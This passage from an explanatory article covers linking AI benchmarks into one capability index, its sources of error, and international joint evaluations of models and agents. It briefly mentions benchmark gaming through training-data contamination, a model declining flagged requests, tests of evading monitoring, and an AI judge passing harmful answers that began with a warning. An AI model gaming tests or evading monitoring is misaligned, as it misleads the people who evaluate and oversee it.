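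- The old test has a difficulty of 100, because A scores 50% on it.
- B has a capability of 100 + 10 ln(0.9/0.1), or about 122.
- The new test has a difficulty of 122 + 10 ln(0.8/0.2), or about 136.
- C has a capability of 136 + 10 ln(0.6/0.4), or about 140.

C is therefore about 40 points above A, although they have no test in common. But this comparison depends on B. If B had scored 30% on the new test instead of 20%, the new test would seem easier, and C and every other model that took only that test would come out more than five points lower. The gaps between those models would stay the same. A wrong label on a bottle of Standard Seawater has the same effect on all the samples measured with it.

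An error of this size would be ordinary. The mean squared error of Ho and colleagues' fit is 0.0098, so scores typically differ from the fitted curve by about ten percentage points. With four shared models instead of one, the error in the link would be half as large if the models' errors were independent.

The example also assumed the slopes were known. If the new test's slope is unknown, the table has four scores for five unknown values, and many solutions fit perfectly. With a slope of 0.05, for example, the new test's difficulty would be about 150 and C's capability about 158. Running A on the new test could show which slope is right, because A should score 3% if the slope is 0.1 and 8% if it is 0.05. But on a test of 100 questions, a difference of five right answers could easily be luck.

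A good linking model therefore scores in the middle on both tests. Epoch includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after allowing for guessing and similar effects.

### How stable the fitted scale is

Ho and colleagues varied most of their choices to see whether the results changed. Changing the benchmark that fixes the scale made little difference to the estimated capabilities. Requiring fewer benchmarks per model left most capabilities about the same but produced more outliers, as one would expect from weaker links.

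They also repeated the fit 100 times, dropping a random subset of the benchmarks each time. In their original fit, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Across the 100 trials, the median was 0.54, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. This trend averages over many models, so it can be stable even if a single model's position is not. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimated trend to 0.42.

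Next they replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line explained 86.8% of the variance in the scores and the curve 86.4%. The data therefore don't show which shape is right, but the shape determines how much capability a given rise in score represents. Epoch describes its scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That holds only if all benchmarks follow logistic curves. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale, bend the curves of the harder benchmarks to match, and predict the same scores. This would change the apparent speed of progress but not the order of the models.

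All these tests reuse the same scores, so they cannot reveal an error common to most benchmarks. For an outside check, the paper compared its capability estimates with METR's "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Estimated capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. This is encouraging, but both quantities have risen quickly over the years, so they would correlate to some extent anyway.

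Changes in the speed of progress are harder to establish. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence then has to confirm.

### The scores in late 2026

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 when it led the index. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Linking can make benchmarks comparable, but the combined score still doesn't measure abilities that none of them test.

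Epoch refits all models together when it adds results, so a model's score can move slightly even if nobody has tested it again. In the 2025 paper, adding the data from before 2023 lowered GPT-5's estimated capability from 2.65 to 2.61. Anyone comparing two models should therefore take both scores from the same fit, just as oceanographers should take both batch corrections from the same table.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, used it in a debate about how AI developers could slow down together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A developer that always measures loss on the same text doesn't need to link the results. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in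 *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe how OpenAI used one fixed dataset from its own code for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5.

Kaplan objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same gap between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Kaplan would therefore use a capability number such as the ECI, along with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

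The two versions of the index agree fairly well. Epoch gives o1 142.7, almost the same as Anthropic's 142.5. It gives o3 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, so Anthropic's 149 is just outside. Epoch's interval does not cover the effect of choosing other benchmarks, and Anthropic's version includes internal ones, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A two-point difference matters little in a chart, but it could decide whether a developer has crossed a limit. The limit would also have to specify a fixed version of the index, because refitting could otherwise move a model across it. A developer trying to stay below the limit would benefit from low scores, which reverses the usual incentive.

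机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts also show an unreleased model from November that scores well above Fable 5.2. Epoch cannot put this model on its own scale until it can test it.

### More than one ability

A single capability number works if models that are better at one kind of task are equally far ahead at others. Oceanographers make a similar assumption when they infer salinity from conductivity alone, but AI abilities vary more than the proportions of sea salts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In a separate analysis cited in the paper, Greg Burnham found that two components explained most of the variation between models. The first was general capability, and he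 called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

Epoch also publishes separate scores for some subjects, which show what specialisation does to a link. Lee gives these figures for two leading models:

| | General | Software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Suppose a new software test shares only one model with the general tests. If that model is GPT-6 Astra, its software result looks two points lower than its general capability suggests, so the new test seems two points harder than it is. If the shared model is Claude Fable 5.1, the test seems three points easier. The choice of linking model therefore shifts the estimates for all models that took only the new test by five points, about four months of progress at the recent rate. Adding more shared models helps only if they have different strengths, so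 ten Claude models would mostly repeat the same error.

### Training on the test and changing the conditions

If a test's questions were in a model's training data, the model's score overstates its capability. When that model is also the link between two tests, the error spreads to models that weren't trained on the questions, and its direction depends on which test leaked. Suppose B would have scored 80% on the old test, but scored 90% because the questions were in its training data. Its capability then comes out as 122 instead of 114, so the new test seems eight points too hard and C's capability comes out eight points too high. If the new test's questions had been in B's training data instead, that test would seem too easy and C's capability would come out too low. Old tests have usually been public for longer, so the first case, which exaggerates progress, is probably more common.

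Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had published results with benchmarks on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, to keep the difficulty similar. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. (The paper gives this as a sixth of a year, but it is more than a fifth.) Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so this one could be due to chance. The test is also indirect, since a developer can publish a result without training for the benchmark, or train for it without publishing. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leading closed ones than they are.

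Linking also assumes that the shared model ran the same way on both tests. Many of the paper's scores came from outside sources that gave models different tools and instructions. When a model had several results, Ho and colleagues used the best one. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an article about the paper, lists testing models under the same conditions as future work.

Scores listed under one model name can come from different systems. Claude Fable 5, a recent model, declined some requests that its safeguards had flagged. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators could either count these as failures or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded the older model being used on about 8% of tasks. On a test where Fable 5 would otherwise score 80%, counting a random 8% of tasks as failures would lower its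 score to about 74%. With a slope of 0.1, that drop equals 3.6 points of capability. If one test counted refusals as failures and the other used the older model, the link between them would be wrong by about that much.

### Comparison with the seawater offset table

Oceanographers link batches of Standard Seawater in much the same way, and there too a connection through several shared batches is more reliable than a connection through one. In both systems, errors accumulate between items that are many links apart.

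Linking is easier for seawater because every batch has a salinity close to 35, so a salinometer measures the old and new batches equally well. New AI benchmarks are deliberately harder, so models that did moderately well on the old test tend to do badly on the new one. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests moving to problems that nobody has solved. These could measure what the best models can do, but they would be hard to link, because a score of zero shows only that a problem is far above a model's level.

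A stored model has an advantage over stored water because its weights do not change. Oceanographers can no longer measure a 1980 batch of Standard Seawater to check its original label, but an evaluator with a copy of an open-weight model from 2024 can run it on a new test in 2034 and so link that test to older ones. The model cannot have seen the new questions in training.

The test conditions can still change, for example through new software, different instructions or a longer time limit, but the evaluator can check by running the stored model again on an old test. If the score differs by more than chance allows, something about the test must have changed, since the model is the same. When Standard Seawater and JAMSTEC's second reference water start to differ, oceanographers can't be sure which one is changing, because it could be either.

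Evaluators depend on the developer for access to a closed model. Anthropic, for example, temporarily suspended access to Claude Fable 5. Both models that fix the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are closed. If their developers withdraw them, Epoch can keep using their old scores but can link the two models to new tests only through other models.

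## Several laboratories running the same AI evaluation

A stored model can link old and new tests only if the evaluators who run it get the same score. Metrologists call the agreement between results *repeatability* when one team repeats a measurement with the same setup, and *reproducibility* when different teams measure the same thing, usually with different equipment.

AI scores can vary even when one team repeats a test without changing anything. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most probable next word, but NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that outputs still vary, for example because of how a provider batches requests. Providers may also run the same model at different numerical precision or with different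 limits on text length, so two teams that name the same model may be testing slightly different systems.

### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes this pilot, which used three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some unanswerable questions. Only the US institute ran the third, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages.

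On GSM8K, the first scores differed by more than five percentage points, although all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. They shared their code and logs and found that their software extracted the final answer differently and allowed responses of different lengths. Correcting these differences raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4 ± 0.5%. The UK's score was 94.8 ± 0.6%.

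The ± figures match the standard errors expected from GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. They show how much a score might change with other questions of the same kind. But the institutes used the same questions, so this error largely cancels out in the difference between their scores. The remaining gap of 1.6 points may be a real effect of the setup. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, while the UK apparently used different ones.

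For SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The F1 score in the table is higher when an answer contains the words of the reference answer and few other words.

| Institute | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

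All of these scores could be correct, because each describes the model with a particular prompt. Their standard deviation is 4.7 points, more than ten times the uncertainties the institutes stated. Three scores give only a rough estimate of the spread, but an institute that wanted its score to hold for any reasonable prompt would have to state an uncertainty of about that size. The Network suggested registering test plans in advance, and found it useful to report the range of scores across prompting strategies.

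### Translating, judging and marking

The next two exercises had nine participants each: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first exercise, from early 2025. The participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy breaches, intellectual property violations, and attempts to override the model's instructions. A third model judged the responses, and then people marked them too.

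Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different software environments. The other participants mostly translated prompts and marked responses, so the exercise gives more evidence about agreement between the judge and people than about agreement between laboratories. The judge and the human markers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four other languages. The judge often accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information.

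In one Japanese test of 400 responses, people marked 81 as unacceptable. The judge flagged 41 of these and no others. The human markers could see the judge's verdicts and may have been reluctant to overrule them, which could explain why the test recorded no false alarms. The Japanese team recommended hiding the verdicts and the name of the model. Vij and colleagues also called for repeated runs, trials of several judges and judge instructions, and prompts adapted to each culture.

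The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, whose results the Network first published in July 2025. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and two other models judged what they did. People disagreed with one judge on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23% to 41%. This time the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet. That may have increased the disagreement, but the agents' actions were also harder to assess than a chatbot's answers.

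Teams can differ even in how they calculate a score. The Canadian chapter on Farsi gives one agent's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while the French chapter gives 60%. Leaving out eight tasks that nobody could assess could explain the gap, since 89 passes are 57.1% of 156 tasks and 60.1% of 148. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on what counts as a pass for ambiguous tasks, and reporting separate pass rates for different kinds of risk.

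South Korea and Singapore also ran a joint exercise, described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The exercise tested whether agents could complete multi-step tasks, such as those in customer service, without leaking sensitive data.

### How much the setup changes the score

The other part of the third exercise measured how individual settings affected results on hacking tasks. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from Intercode. An agent solves such a task by finding a hidden string of text, so success does not depend on anyone's judgement. The three teams first ran a common baseline with ten attempts at each task. Each team then varied different settings, so the published effects show differences between settings, not between laboratories.

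The baseline shows how poor repeatability can be. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 39. The uncertainty of the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The table shows what happened on Intercode when the teams changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Score fell by about 39% | Little effect |
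| Extra reasoning instructions | 67.5% to 62.0% | 56.5% to 55.6% |
| Step-by-step instructions with an example | 67.5% to 62.8% | 56.5% to 50.8% |
| Python tool removed | About 13 times the text processed | About 120 times |

The report's list of key findings swaps the two models' responses to temperature, but the detailed analysis shows that Model E was the sensitive one. Model F may have been less sensitive because other settings already restricted it to the more probable words. In the part on fraud and leaks, South Korea varied an agent's temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect. A temperature that is harmless for one model can therefore lower another's score considerably.

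A statistical model covering both benchmarks found no significant effect of the prompts, but Model F's success rate on Intercode fell by nearly six points with the step-by-step prompt. That rate had a standard deviation of 5.5 points between attempts, so the average of ten attempts has a standard error of only about 1.7 points. The drop may well be real for these 79 tasks but not a reliable guide to others.

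Removing a tool had less effect than one might expect because the agents worked around the loss. Without the Python tool, they ran Python from the command line, and without the command-line tools, they ran the same commands from Python. Doubling the text limit also produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had hit the original limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks.

Faults in the test software were a more serious problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the agents could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and all 20 attempts failed. If a model could otherwise have solved that task, this fault alone took 1.3 points off its score. Another team's software might not have the same fault, which is a reason to read the logs before comparing scores.

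### What evaluators should report

In December 2025, the Network confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, keep full logs of the model's answers and the judge's marking, and record the model version, provider, exact code version and all settings.

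NAAIMES recommends that evaluators who compare models always use the same grader and criteria. Evaluators may need different prompts to bring out what each model can do, but they should choose those prompts using questions that don't count toward the final score. This approach is sensible for comparing models, but using the same grader throughout doesn't show how much a score depends on that grader.

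The document builds on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI 800-2 covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft of voluntary practices, open for comment until 31 March 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims suitably. NAAIMES still cited the initial draft in July.

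NIST published AI 800-3, on statistical models, as a finished report in February. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all questions of that kind. Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST wants evaluators to say which accuracy they mean and to disclose the assumptions behind their statistics.

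The report also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The second kind measures repeatability. The report's example is two sets of problems on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. The logic problems were more alike in difficulty, but the models' answers to any one question varied more. NIST demonstrated the method on 22 models and three benchmarks, but measuring reproducibility would also require several laboratories.

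(A third document, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), proposes a general way to design assessments for particular uses. It appeared in August as a draft for comment.)

### A small comparison on the metrology model

In a metrology comparison, each laboratory measures the same sample and states its uncertainty before seeing the others' results. For two laboratories with results x₁ and x₂ and expanded uncertainties U₁ and U₂, one can then calculate

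E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²).

If E is above 1, the stated uncertainties don't explain the difference. For the UK and US scores on SQuAD2.0, doubling the ± figures gives

E = 9.4 / √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 9.4.

The comparisons of seawater conductivity also revealed uncertainties that were too small, though by much less. The 2024 pilot also differed from such a comparison because Singapore revised its GSM8K score after the institutes had debugged their code together. Debugging together was a good way to find the fault, but the later agreement does not show how well independent evaluators would agree. The original score of 89.9% is better evidence of that.

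The smallest equivalent for AI would need an organiser, three laboratories and 500 questions, and would have three parts.

| Part | What is the same for everyone | What can vary | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Model weights, questions, prompts, settings and final grader | Hardware, software and random choices | Differences in running the model |
| Stored outputs | 500 written answers and the marking criteria | Each laboratory's grader | Differences between graders |
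| Blind regrading | 200 of those answers and each laboratory's own grader | Order and date of marking | Each grader's inconsistency |

For the first part, each laboratory would run an open-weight model five times on all 500 questions. One grader would mark all the answers. Differences between runs at one laboratory measure repeatability, and any further differences between laboratories come from the way they run the model. If σ_L is the standard deviation between laboratories and σ_W the typical standard deviation between repeated answers to one question, a laboratory's average score has a variance of

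σ_L² + σ_W² / (500 × 5).

If σ_L is 2 percentage points and σ_W is 30, the second term contributes 0.6 points to the standard uncertainty. More runs would reduce that term but not σ_L, which a laboratory working alone could not detect.

In the second part, every laboratory marks the same stored answers, so differences in how they run the model don't affect the scores. The answers should come from several AI systems, because a grader's errors can depend on which system wrote them. Using the same answers also makes the comparison more sensitive. If two equally strict graders disagree on 50 of the 500 answers, the expanded uncertainty of the difference between their scores is 2 × √50 / 500, or 2.8 percentage points. If each had marked a different 500 answers and passed about 75%, the uncertainty would be about 5.5 percentage points.

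A few weeks later, the organiser would send back 200 of the answers, reordered and renumbered, without the earlier verdicts or the names of the systems. A human marker who changes 20 verdicts is inconsistent on 10% of answers, even if the changes cancel in the total score. South Korean reviewers in the second exercise changed their minds when they marked responses again. For an automated grader, the same check would reveal random variation or an unannounced update.

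Before the first part, the laboratories would register their methods and state an uncertainty for each score. That uncertainty should leave out variation from the choice of questions, because every laboratory uses the same ones. Including it would make the intervals too wide and could hide real differences between laboratories.

Suppose two laboratories would normally report scores of 70% and 76% for the model. If their scores differ by two points in the first part and by four in the second, in the same direction, then differences in running the model and in grading the answers account for the whole six-point gap. If the two differences add up to only three points, the other three might come from the laboratories' usual prompts. To test this, each laboratory could run the model again with its own prompt and have the common grader mark the answers.
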